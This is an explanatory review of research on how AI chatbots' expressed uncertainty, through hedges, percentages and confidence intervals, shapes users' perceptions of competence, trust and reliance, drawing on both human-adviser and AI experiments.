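# How AI systems' expressed uncertainty affects perceived competence and trust

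## What expressed uncertainty is and how its effects are measured

Expressed uncertainty is any sign in an AI system's output, whether in words, numbers or labels, that the output may be wrong. Most research on it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their wrong answers can read as fluently as their right ones, so signs of doubt are among the few clues users have that an answer may be wrong. Researchers have run experiments to test whether people think less of a system that expresses uncertainty, whether they trust it more or less, and whether they make better decisions with its help.

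Suppose someone asks a chatbot what year the Suez Canal opened. It might reply "1869," "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1869," or "1869 (70% confident)." All three replies give the same correct year. The second begins with a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens the commitment to a claim, and the third expresses the doubt as a number. The first has no marker of uncertainty, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that readers take plain statements like this as confident assertions.

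A system can also refuse to answer because it lacks the knowledge or confidence to do so. Developers express uncertainty about whole models as well as single answers, most fully in a system card, a document they publish with a model to report its tested abilities, limitations, risks and safeguards.

### Confidence in the model, in the words and in the reader

Model confidence is the probability that a model's answer is right, as estimated from the model's internal scores, whether or not the user sees it. A language model writes by scoring the possible next pieces of text. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can convert the scores for the letters A to D into probabilities and treat the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this with two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People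 Think They Know*. Short-answer questions have no fixed list of options, so for answers like "1869" they showed a version of GPT-4o its own answer, asked it whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

A chatbot generates the percentage in its reply as text, like the rest of the answer, and that percentage need not match the model's internal probability. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 openly available models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the internal probabilities on eight tasks. The average correlation across individual answers was 0.135, where 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none. At least for these models, then, a user who reads "70% confident" as a report of the internal probability is mostly mistaken.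 Zhang and colleagues don't treat the internal probabilities as a true measure of the model's knowledge, since those can be badly off too.

Researchers can also measure how much confidence users perceive in an answer. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, showed native speakers of seven languages answers that GPT-5 mini had worded with varying degrees of certainty. For each answer, the speakers gave a lower and an upper limit on how likely the AI seemed to think it was right. The English speakers' ranges were on average about 23 percentage points wide, so even one reader takes a word like "probably" to mean a range of probabilities. Italian and Hindi speakers took the least certain phrases to convey more confidence than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers took the most certain phrases to convey less. With only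 seven to ten usable raters per language, and different phrases in each, these differences between languages are suggestive at best.

Because the ranges are wide, some researchers have dropped point values. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) models the confidence a sentence conveys as a spread of readers' judgements, using a Beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1). The curve's mean gives the typical reading, and its concentration reflects how closely readers agree.

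How confident a user thinks the AI is can differ from how likely she thinks its answer is to be right. She may understand "70% confident" and still put the chance at 50% because she has seen chatbots get dates wrong before. Terranova and colleagues asked participants what the AI seemed to believe, while Steyvers and colleagues, who found that people often misjudge what models know, asked participants for their own estimate that the answer was right. Users also attach several meanings to the word "confidence", so two studies that both report "perceived confidence" may not have measured the same thing.

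### Competence, trust and reliance

Perceived competence is how able and knowledgeable a user judges a system to be. Trust is the user's attitude that they can depend on the system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with the system's answer, and researchers usually measure it by whether the user's final decision matches that answer.

Perceived competence, trust and reliance can easily differ. A lawyer may think a translation system is excellent but refuse to paste a confidential contract into it because she does not know who will see the text. She considers the system highly competent, but has little trust in it for this purpose and does not rely on it at all. Someone else may distrust the same system but use it all day because his firm has dismissed its translators.

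Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which much of this research still draws on, explains the gaps with a model from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this model, so someone who trusts an automatic system may still not use it if there is no time to switch it on or if doing so takes more effort than it saves.

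Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. The choice of definition can change a study's conclusion. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked users of a fictional AI search engine how trustworthy it was and how much they wanted to use it. People who saw answers that sometimes began with "I'm not sure, but" or similar words rated its trustworthiness 3.86 out of 5, against 3.90 among people who saw no hedges, a difference well within chance. They rated their wish to use it 2.91, against 3.25. A study that asked only one of these questions would have reported either that hedging has no effect on trust or that it reduces it, depending on the question.

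Mayer and colleagues also supplied the usual account of what makes a party seem trustworthy: ability (the skills to do the task), benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that person accepts). A perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. In their example, a junior employee might not confide a mistake to a potential mentor who is highly able and known for integrity, because the mentor has no particular attachment to her and might use the information to benefit the company at her expense.

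The split helps explain why the effect of a hedge is hard to predict. "I'm not sure" may lower a user's estimate of a system's ability and raise their estimate of its integrity, so an overall trust score could rise, fall or stay the same. The theory fits software imperfectly, because Mayer and colleagues wrote about parties that others perceive as acting with a will of their own. It is unclear what people mean when they rate a search engine's benevolence. Researchers still ask users such questions, using scales written for other settings.

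Overreliance is accepting a system's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting its answer when it is right. Both problems predate chatbots. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. A warning that reduces overreliance could easily worsen underreliance, so whether a fall in reliance is good depends on which answers people stop accepting.

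### Calibration and discrimination

Expressed doubt can help people only if it appears on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

The common measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence (60–70%, 70–80% and so on), takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

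$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and $\mathrm{conf}$ and $\mathrm{acc}$ are their average confidence and their accuracy. Zero is perfect.

For discrimination, researchers use the area under the curve, or AUC. The name comes from a graph, but the number has a simple meaning. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

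$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{N_{R}N_{W}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_R}\sum_{j=1}^{N_W}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}(C_i>C_j)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(C_i=C_j)\Bigr]$$

$N_R$ and $N_W$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, $C_i$ and $C_j$ are their confidences, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A value of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means the confidences rank right answers above wrong ones no better than chance.

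Take ten answers, of which seven are right and three wrong, and three ways of attaching confidence to them.

| Answers | Outcome | "Always 70%" | "90% or 60%" | "100% or 40%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | right | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| 6–7 | right | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| 8–10 | wrong | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| **AUC** | | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The system that always states 70% is perfectly calibrated. All ten answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the gap is zero. But its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, because it is the same for every answer. There are 7 × 3 = 21 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. Every pair is a tie and counts as half, so the AUC is 10.5/21 = 0.5.

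The system that states 90% or 60% has worse calibration. Its 90% answers are all right, a gap of 0.1, and only two of its five 60% answers are right, a gap of 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. But in 15 of the 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence. The other six pairs are ties, and counting each as half gives (15 + 3)/21 ≈ 0.86. A user with time to check five answers would check the ones marked 60% and catch all three errors. With "always 70%", she would have to pick five at random and catch 1.5 errors on average.

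Replacing 90% with 100% and 60% with 40% removes the calibration error but does not change the AUC, because the answers stay in the same order. Developers can therefore correct a system's confidence levels afterwards if it ranks its answers well, but relabelling cannot produce a ranking if the system gives every answer 70% confidence.

ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the 0.15 above combines underconfidence at 90% with overconfidence at 60%. It also came into use with systems that pick one label from a list. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that ECE misses much of what can go wrong in longer text, where a single reply may contain a dozen claims that each deserve a different degree of confidence.

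Lee and See apply both ideas to the user's trust. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and it has good resolution when it changes noticeably as the system's capability changes. A user who trusts a chatbot moderately on every topic has poor resolution, like the system that always states 70%.

### Taking advice and then deciding

The standard experiment, called the judge-advisor design, comes from research on how people take advice from one another. A participant gets a question, receives advice and gives a final answer. When the advisor is an AI system, researchers can hedge the advice for some participants but not others and compare what the two groups do.

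Reliance can be measured by agreement, the share of final answers that match the advice, but people can agree with an AI system without relying on it. In Kim and colleagues' study, which used yes-or-no medical questions, people who saw the system's unhedged answers matched them 80.9% of the time. People who never saw those answers still matched them 58.4% of the time, through what they knew, looked up or guessed. Only the difference, about 22 percentage points, reflects the system's influence.

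Agreement is still useful for comparing groups. If participants are randomly assigned to see hedges or not, both groups will on average have the same share of people who would have reached the system's answer anyway, so a drop in agreement can be attributed to the hedges. Researchers can then separate the questions where the advice was right from those where it was wrong to see whether the drop reflects more underreliance or less overreliance.

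Many researchers prefer a design in which participants answer first, see the advice and may then revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used this design. Recording the first answer shows whether the advice changed it. Suppose someone wrongly believes that a canal opened in 1859, a chatbot gives the same wrong date, and the person answers 1859. The traditional count treats this as overreliance because the person accepted a wrong answer, even though the advice didn't change their answer. More recent measures count only questions on which the person and the system initially disagreed.

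The simplest measure of reliance is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the system's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses two measures that account for who was right. Suppose a participant starts out wrong on ten questions where the advice is right, and switches on eight. Her relative AI reliance is 8/10. On ten other questions she starts out right and the advice is wrong, and she keeps her own answer on four. Her relative self-reliance is 4/10. Her switch fraction is 14/20, which doesn't show that eight of the switches were to right answers and six were to wrong ones.

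The weight of advice measures how far a person moves a numerical estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first guesses that a canal is 100 km long, sees an AI estimate of 200 km and settles on 150 km has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice only works with questions they can attempt unaided. Kim and colleagues skipped this step because they had chosen questions that most laypeople could not answer without help. Committing to an answer first may also make people more critical of the advice than they would be at home, where they usually ask the chatbot straight away. In addition, 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices rather than experts, often on tasks in which they had no stake.

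The design also fits ordinary chatbot use poorly. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that people go back and forth with a chatbot, use one sentence and ignore the next, and may never reach a point where they accept or reject "the advice". One alternative is to study real conversations. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to sort users' replies to chatbot answers into accepting, checking ("Are you sure?") and challenging ("That's wrong"). Of some 369,000 replies to a claim or recommendation that the user could have checked, 28.7% checked or challenged it. Answers with hedges drew more of both, with a slight tilt towards checking. That fits the idea that hedges prompt people to verify, but chatbots may also hedge more on questions where users would have queried the answer anyway. The transcripts also don't record what happened outside the chat, so a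 user who looked the answer up and found it correct can appear in the data as having simply accepted it.

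## Human advisers who admit uncertainty

In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, Gaertig and Simmons's *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018) found that people thought less of advisers who said they were unsure, but did not mind advice that was itself uncertain. This partly supports the conventional view that clients dislike doubt. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) illustrates that view with a well-known line from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which says that an unbiased appreciation of uncertainty "is not what people and organizations want".

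### An unsure adviser and uncertain advice

In six of the studies, online participants predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more for correct predictions. Other studies used different forecasts, such as stock prices. The instructions attributed each piece of advice to a different person. All of it was good, because the researchers had taken it from betting markets. They varied separately how sure the adviser sounded and how certain the prediction was, which allows four kinds of sentence:

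| | Certain advice | Uncertain advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident adviser** | "The Cubs will win." | "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win." |
| **Unsure adviser** | "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win." | "I am not sure, but I think there is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win." |

Advisers who say "I am not sure" are describing their own knowledge, and someone else may have information they lack. Even someone who knew everything about baseball could say "a 57% chance" with complete confidence, because it describes the game.

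Participants judged how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed. They gave clearly lower ratings when the adviser said "I am not sure, but". According to *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a researcher's blog post about the paper, they rated percentages higher than flat predictions, whether the adviser said "a 57% chance" or "about a 57% chance". Giving a range or saying that one team was "more likely" to win did not lower the ratings. Participants were also no less willing to follow the uncertain advice.

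In two further studies, participants chose between two advisers. When Adviser 1 made definite predictions and Adviser 2 gave approximate chances, 82.4% chose Adviser 2. When the advisers swapped styles, 83.8% chose Adviser 1.

Participants may have liked the percentages because they were informative rather than because they conveyed modesty. Horacio Falcão and Alena Komaromi, writing in INSEAD Knowledge, note that participants preferred figures such as 73% or 85% to figures close to 50%, which are little help in making a prediction.

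"Probably" was an exception. When an otherwise confident adviser said that a team "will probably win", participants rated the advice lower than a flat prediction. This is hard to explain, because "probably" describes the game, just as "more likely" does, and is no vaguer. Perhaps people hear "probably" as the speaker backing away from a prediction, and "more likely" as a comparison of the two teams. "I am 57% confident that" was also an exception. It describes the adviser, yet participants rated advice in this form the same as a flat prediction. The distinction between an unsure adviser and uncertain advice explains most of the results, but not how people respond to every phrase.

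People may not consider why an adviser is uncertain. Woo (2025), in *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, ran five experiments on whether it matters that an adviser's wording fits the kind of uncertainty involved, such as missing knowledge or chance. Participants paid little attention to the fit.

### Why confidence persuades and when it backfires

The low ratings for "I am not sure" fit what psychologists call the confidence heuristic, in which people take confidence as a sign of knowledge. In a 2004 study, Price and Stone showed participants two advisers who forecast whether stocks would rise or fall. Both advisers always picked the same direction, but one was 15 percentage points more confident, saying 80% where the other said 65%. Participants preferred the more confident adviser, even though they had seen how the stocks turned out and the other adviser was better calibrated.

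The calibration hypothesis, by contrast, predicts that overconfidence reduces credibility once people discover the errors. In studies from 2007 and 2008, Tenney and colleagues gave people fictional eyewitness testimony. An error badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did much less harm to that of a witness who had sounded less sure.

Both hypotheses predict that a stranger with no track record gains by sounding sure, but they differ on what happens once people learn whether the adviser was right. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, therefore controlled what people learned about the adviser's accuracy. In their first study, 184 people, nearly all students, estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. After a first estimate, they received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture. The adviser gave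 a ten-pound range and a confidence level, which averaged 95% for some participants and 30% for others. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight after each one.

Participants rated advisers' credibility on a five-point scale. They gave accurate advisers 4.00 if confident and 3.67 if not, and inaccurate advisers 2.23 if confident and 2.84 if not. Confidence helped the advisers who were right and hurt those who were wrong, as the calibration hypothesis predicts. How far people moved their estimates towards the advice depended on whether the adviser had been right, and confidence made no reliable difference to it.

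The second study, with 377 participants, varied whether people learned how accurate the adviser was. One group was told for free, one was never told, and one could find out by giving up a lottery ticket. Participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The table shows the average weight of advice, from 0 for ignoring the adviser to 1 for adopting the adviser's estimate.

| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
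|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Costs a lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When feedback was free, the difference in how much people followed confident and unconfident advisers was small enough to be chance. Without feedback the difference was large, and people also rated the confident advisers as more credible, at 3.54 against 3.20. When feedback had a price, people rated the two kinds of adviser about equally credible but still followed the confident ones more, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect. Sah and colleagues analysed each group separately, which leaves some doubt about whether the difference was larger with priced feedback than with free feedback, though the contrast between free feedback and none is clearer.

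Confidence also discouraged checking. Among participants who could buy feedback, 53% of those with an unconfident adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. The adviser's accuracy made no difference to how often people bought feedback. Even people whose confident adviser was always wrong, who had the most to gain from checking, checked no more than those whose confident adviser was always right. Because the researchers assigned the advisers' confidence at random, this is firmer evidence that an adviser's doubt prompts checking than the chatbot transcripts that Biswas and Lin studied.

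These results seem to conflict with the 2018 studies, in which stating a 57% chance did an adviser no harm. But the unconfident advisers in the weight study expressed much more doubt, with an average confidence of 30%. They were also unsure about a weight, which someone could have measured, whereas nobody can know the result of a baseball game in advance.

### Confidence intervals and varying confidence

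The 2018 paper dealt mainly with how people rate advice, while Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, studied whether people act on it. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants forecast numbers such as the total points in a football game or the number of COVID-19 deaths by a certain date. They then saw an adviser's best guess, either alone or with a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true answer with a stated probability. For example, one adviser's best guess was 45 points, with a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own forecast or the adviser's for a cash bonus.

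In 11 of the 12 studies, participants relied more on advice that included an interval, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The difference was usually small. In the largest study, participants chose the adviser's forecast 33.1% of the time with an interval and 30.4% without one. Wider intervals increased reliance about as much as narrower ones. In the last study, the figures were 40.6% with a 75% interval, 40.8% with a 95% interval, and 34.8% with none.

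Admitting uncertainty can also increase overreliance on bad advice. In one study, the adviser's forecasts were random, and participants' own guesses were more accurate on average. Yet adding an interval to the forecasts raised the share of participants' choices that went to the adviser from 31.1% to 35.4%.

This seems to be partly because people think better of a forecast with an interval. In the last study, they rated the advice as more accurate when it included one, even though the best guess was the same. People can also see from an interval that their own guess is far off. In eight of the 11 studies where Gaertig and Simmons could check this, the interval significantly increased reliance on the advice among people whose own forecast fell outside it. The effect was weaker and less consistent among people whose forecast fell inside it, and in the COVID-19 study the interval made them rely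 on the advice less.

Advisers who make several forecasts can also gain from varying their confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people see varied confidence as a sign of expertise. An adviser could even seem more expert by lowering average confidence while varying it more. This makes some sense, since constant confidence can't help anyone tell right forecasts from wrong ones. But variation helps only if the adviser is more confident in the forecasts that are more likely to be right, and people who don't see the outcomes can't check this.

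Palmeira and Heath also found that not everyone follows the confidence heuristic. They gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems whose intuitive answers are wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation suggested that certainty was justified.

### What may not carry over to machines

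In 10 of the 12 studies of confidence intervals, the adviser was a statistical model rather than a person. Intervals tended to increase reliance on both models and people. In Sah and colleagues' research, participants read the advice on a computer, so tone of voice and body language cannot explain the results.

People may start with different expectations of an AI system, though. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with an adviser, either a language model or another participant, who argued for an assigned answer. The language models persuaded them 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%. The models may have argued better, so the gap doesn't show what people expect of machines in general. Still, a system that starts with that much influence can lose more of it by admitting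 doubt, and may also keep much of it afterwards.

Another difference is that a chatbot user may see "I am not sure" from the same system several times a day. Gaertig and Simmons attributed each forecast in their 2018 sports studies to a new person, so the phrase was the only thing participants knew about that adviser. A chatbot user could learn over time which answers warrant the phrase, or stop noticing it.

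Human advisers also risk their reputations. Woo describes earlier research in which people took confidence as a commitment to the advice and sometimes punished advisers whose confidence proved unjustified. A chatbot has no career to damage, so its confidence may count for less as a commitment, although the company behind it has a reputation to protect. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), survey respondents trusted AI less because it lacked empathy and accountability.

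A human adviser can also show the work behind an uncertain answer. Falcão and Komaromi, in INSEAD Knowledge, recommend that advisers show clients that they understand how complicated the situation is. A chatbot can write "it's hard to say" in a second or two, and the user often can't tell whether it searched carefully or used a stock phrase.

The kind of question may matter most. Gaertig and Simmons worked mainly with future events, where an honest adviser has to be uncertain, and they suggest that people may tolerate less uncertainty in areas such as medicine. Many questions that people put to chatbots have settled answers. If a chatbot says "There is a 70% chance that the Suez Canal opened in 1869", the 70% can only describe the system's knowledge, because the date is fixed. Users may therefore hear it much as they would hear "I'm not sure". However, in the last of the interval studies,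 participants estimated how many of 100 people had given a particular answer in an earlier survey, and an interval still made them more likely to follow the adviser, even though that number was already fixed. This result may not extend to well-known facts, because many people expect a chatbot to know when a famous canal opened, while nobody expects an adviser to know how 100 strangers answered a survey.

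## An AI search assistant that says "I'm not sure, but"

In September 2023, Kim and colleagues studied hedged answers by asking 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether the drug spironolactone is officially approved in the US to treat acne. Participants could consult any source. Most also saw answers from "AI system A", a fictional search assistant whose answers came, almost unedited, from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The researchers chose the questions so that four of the assistant's answers were right and four were wrong.

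The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first saw plain answers that began with "Yes" or "No". The second saw first-person hedges on half of the answers ("I'm not sure, but it seems like…"), and the third saw impersonal hedges on half ("There is uncertainty, but it seems like…"). The fourth saw no AI answers.

### Why the hedges fell at random

In the two hedged groups, the researchers assigned hedges to answers at random, so right answers had one as often as wrong answers. If only wrong answers had been hedged, the researchers could not have told whether people rejected them because of the hedge or because other sources contradicted them. Random assignment let them compare reactions to the same answer with and without a hedge. They also did not have to assume that a language model can tell when it is wrong.

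However, the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. Someone who rejected every hedged answer and accepted all the others would have got half the questions right on average, no better than chance. The hedges could improve accuracy only by getting people to check the answers or read them more carefully.

Two years later, real hedges were often not much more informative. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models' wording separated right answers from wrong ones, using the AUC, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-5 mini's ordinary wording scored 0.54 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions and 0.76 on a third. When the researchers told the model to hedge if it was unsure, the scores rose to 0.60, 0.67 and 0.81.

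### Agreement, accuracy and overreliance

| | No AI | Plain answers | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the assistant | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Accuracy, all questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Accuracy where the assistant was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy where the assistant was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |
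| Belief that it is trustworthy (1–5) | – | 3.90 | 4.00 | 3.86 |
| Willingness to use it (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

The percentages are estimates from separate statistical models, so the accuracy figures for right and wrong answers do not average exactly to the overall figure.

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the assistant less often than people who saw plain answers, and they got more questions right. Impersonal hedges had similar effects, but these were small enough to be chance. The assistant was wrong half the time. First-person hedges undid most of the harm it did, but people who saw them still did no better than people with no assistant. People with no assistant were also faster than those who saw plain answers, taking 1.57 minutes a question compared with 2.13. They nearly always searched the internet themselves, while people who saw plain answers said they did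 so for only about a fifth of the questions.

In an analysis they had not planned, Kim and colleagues then looked separately at the questions the assistant got right and wrong. People accepted 67% of the wrong answers without hedges, 60% in the group with impersonal hedges and 52% in the group with first-person hedges. Overreliance was lower with hedges, but it remained well above the 35% of cases in which people without the assistant reached the same wrong answer. People accepted about nine in ten right answers whether or not they saw hedges, so the comparison between groups showed no sign of extra underreliance.

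Both hedged groups showed some underreliance, accepting a smaller share of right answers when they came with a hedge. Acceptance fell from about 93% to 89% in the first-person group and from 94.8% to 83.1% in the impersonal group. Hedges raised people's accuracy on wrong answers by a larger amount, from 43.6% to 52.0% with a first-person hedge and from 32.8% to 48.0% with an impersonal one.

The two comparisons differ because a hedge on one answer can change how people treat the others. People in the first-person group accepted 56% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 67% in the group that never saw hedges. They seem to have become warier of the assistant as a whole. People in the impersonal group accepted unhedged wrong answers as often as the group that never saw hedges, so they were warier only of the hedged answers. The experiment included only four wrong answers, so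 this explanation is still a hypothesis.

Participants' reports about their sources fit the idea that hedges led them to check. The first-person group said they used the assistant's answer for 57% of hedged questions and 73% of unhedged ones, and searched the internet for 34% of hedged questions and 23% of unhedged ones. They did not click the assistant's own links more often when it hedged.

### "I'm not sure" against "it's not clear"

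Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones, but their evidence is weak. They had reason to expect a difference, since marketing research by Oba and Berger had found "I feel like" more persuasive than "It feels like". But when they compared the two hedged groups directly, they found no significant difference in agreement, accuracy or confidence in the assistant's answers. The groups differed clearly only in willingness to use the assistant. On individual answers, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect, lowering agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%. The first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that could be due to chance.

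The hedges also differed in more than the pronoun. Some first-person hedges continued with "I would guess", which sounds less certain than the "it seems like" in every impersonal hedge. A stronger effect of the first-person hedges could therefore come from the word "guess" rather than "I".

People explained the two kinds of hedge differently. When asked why the assistant expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group cited limitations of the system itself, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often cited conflicting sources or a hard question. This difference is close to Gaertig and Simmons's distinction between an unsure adviser and uncertain advice, and it may explain why only the first-person hedges made people less willing to use the assistant.

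The impersonal hedge is a slightly questionable choice for developers. Whether a drug has official approval for acne is a matter of record, so an assistant that replies "it's unclear" suggests that the evidence is in doubt when the assistant has only failed to find the answer.

### What the split in trust means

First-person hedges made people less willing to use the assistant but hardly changed their average rating of its trustworthiness. Users can think an assistant is honest and still not want to use one that leaves the work to them. One participant called it "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust it". In everyday speech, "trust" includes what the researchers measured as willingness to use.

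The flat average may also hide changes in opposite directions, because it combines two statements each on ability, integrity and good intentions. Ratings of the assistant as "competent and effective" were lower with first-person hedges than with plain answers (3.83 versus 4.06), as were ratings of it as capable (3.71 versus 3.91). Ratings of its honesty were higher with the hedges (3.85 versus 3.80), as were ratings of its truthfulness (3.60 versus 3.45). This fits the idea that saying "I'm not sure" makes a system seem somewhat less able but gives it somewhat more perceived integrity. However, Kim and colleagues did not test the statements separately, and each difference is less than twice its standard error, so chance could account for any of them.

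With impersonal hedges, the ability ratings stayed about the same (3.98 and 4.00) and truthfulness rose to 3.85, the largest change on any of the six statements. If a larger study found the same result, impersonal hedges would make an assistant seem more honest without making it seem less competent. But participants rated truthfulness by responding to a negative statement, that the assistant is "NOT truthful", which is easy to misread.

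### How far the result carries

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They received $5 for about 20 minutes and had no personal stake in the medical facts. Of the 656 people who finished, Kim and colleagues excluded 252, mostly for failing attention checks or giving the same answer to every question. Some written replies appeared to come from chatbots. The researchers set the exclusion rules before collecting data, so they could not choose rules to suit the result, but with so many bad responses, a few probably got through.

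The study also measured 13 outcomes and compared several groups on most of them. With a 5% threshold, that many comparisons will produce about one false positive even if hedges have no effect. The falls in agreement and in willingness to use the assistant passed only the 5% threshold. The rise in accuracy and a fall in people's confidence in the assistant's answers, from 3.95 to 3.66 out of 5, are more reliable because they passed a stricter 1% threshold.

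Some of the assistant's errors were easy to catch. When asked whether the allergy drug Benadryl contains more antihistamine than the nasal spray Rhinocort, it answered no, then explained that Benadryl contains an antihistamine and Rhinocort a steroid. Anyone who read to the end could see the contradiction. A hedge that makes people reread an answer will help them catch mistakes like this, but it will help less with a wrong date or dose that is consistent with the rest of the answer.

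The largest problem in applying the result today is the assistant's accuracy. Assistants in 2026 get far fewer than half of such questions wrong, and the fewer the errors, the more a random hedge costs. Suppose an assistant is wrong 5% of the time and its hedges have the effects seen within the first-person group, a loss of 3.7 percentage points on right answers and a gain of 8.4 on wrong ones. The change in accuracy on hedged questions would be

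$$0.05 \times 8.4 - 0.95 \times 3.7 \approx -3.1 \text{ percentage points.}$$

With the impersonal group's figures, the loss in accuracy would be about 10 points. First-person hedges would leave accuracy unchanged if the assistant were wrong about 30% of the time, and impersonal hedges would do so at about 43%. These rough numbers come from an unplanned analysis, and people might react differently to an assistant they know to be accurate. But they show that the gain in accuracy depended on the assistant being often wrong, and that an accurate assistant would have to hedge mainly where it is likely to be wrong.

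A later experiment with the same kind of task found no gain in accuracy. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), Villavicencio, Pan and Wang gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. They displayed the uncertainty as scores instead of hedges. Some participants saw one score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and some saw red shading on each uncertain word. Accuracy was 65.7% without scores and between 61.7% and 64.8% with them, differences that could be due to chance. Shading individual words raised agreement with the assistant from 67.4% to 73.0%. Scores for each reasoning step led people to click fewer links and make fewer web searches.

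The model produced the uncertainty scores itself, and models often give low uncertainty to wrong answers. Unlike a phrase such as "I'm not sure", which can only convey doubt, a low score conveys reassurance. This may be why the displays did not make people more careful. Participants in this experiment were also warier from the start, agreeing with 67% of answers that had no sign of uncertainty, compared with 81% in 2023. Several said chatbots had given them wrong answers before. But all the participants had university degrees, answered partly different questions and had a search box built into the page, so the gap is poor evidence that the public has grown more sceptical.

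### Stronger and weaker wording

Kim and colleagues used hedges of roughly one strength. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, compared dozens of phrases in trivia questions and found that reliance varied widely with the wording. People relied on 4% of answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 16% of those where the system admitted "some uncertainty" but offered a guess, 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Many people apparently hear doubt in "pretty sure", since they relied on more answers (68%) when the system said "I would answer it's", which makes no claim to certainty.

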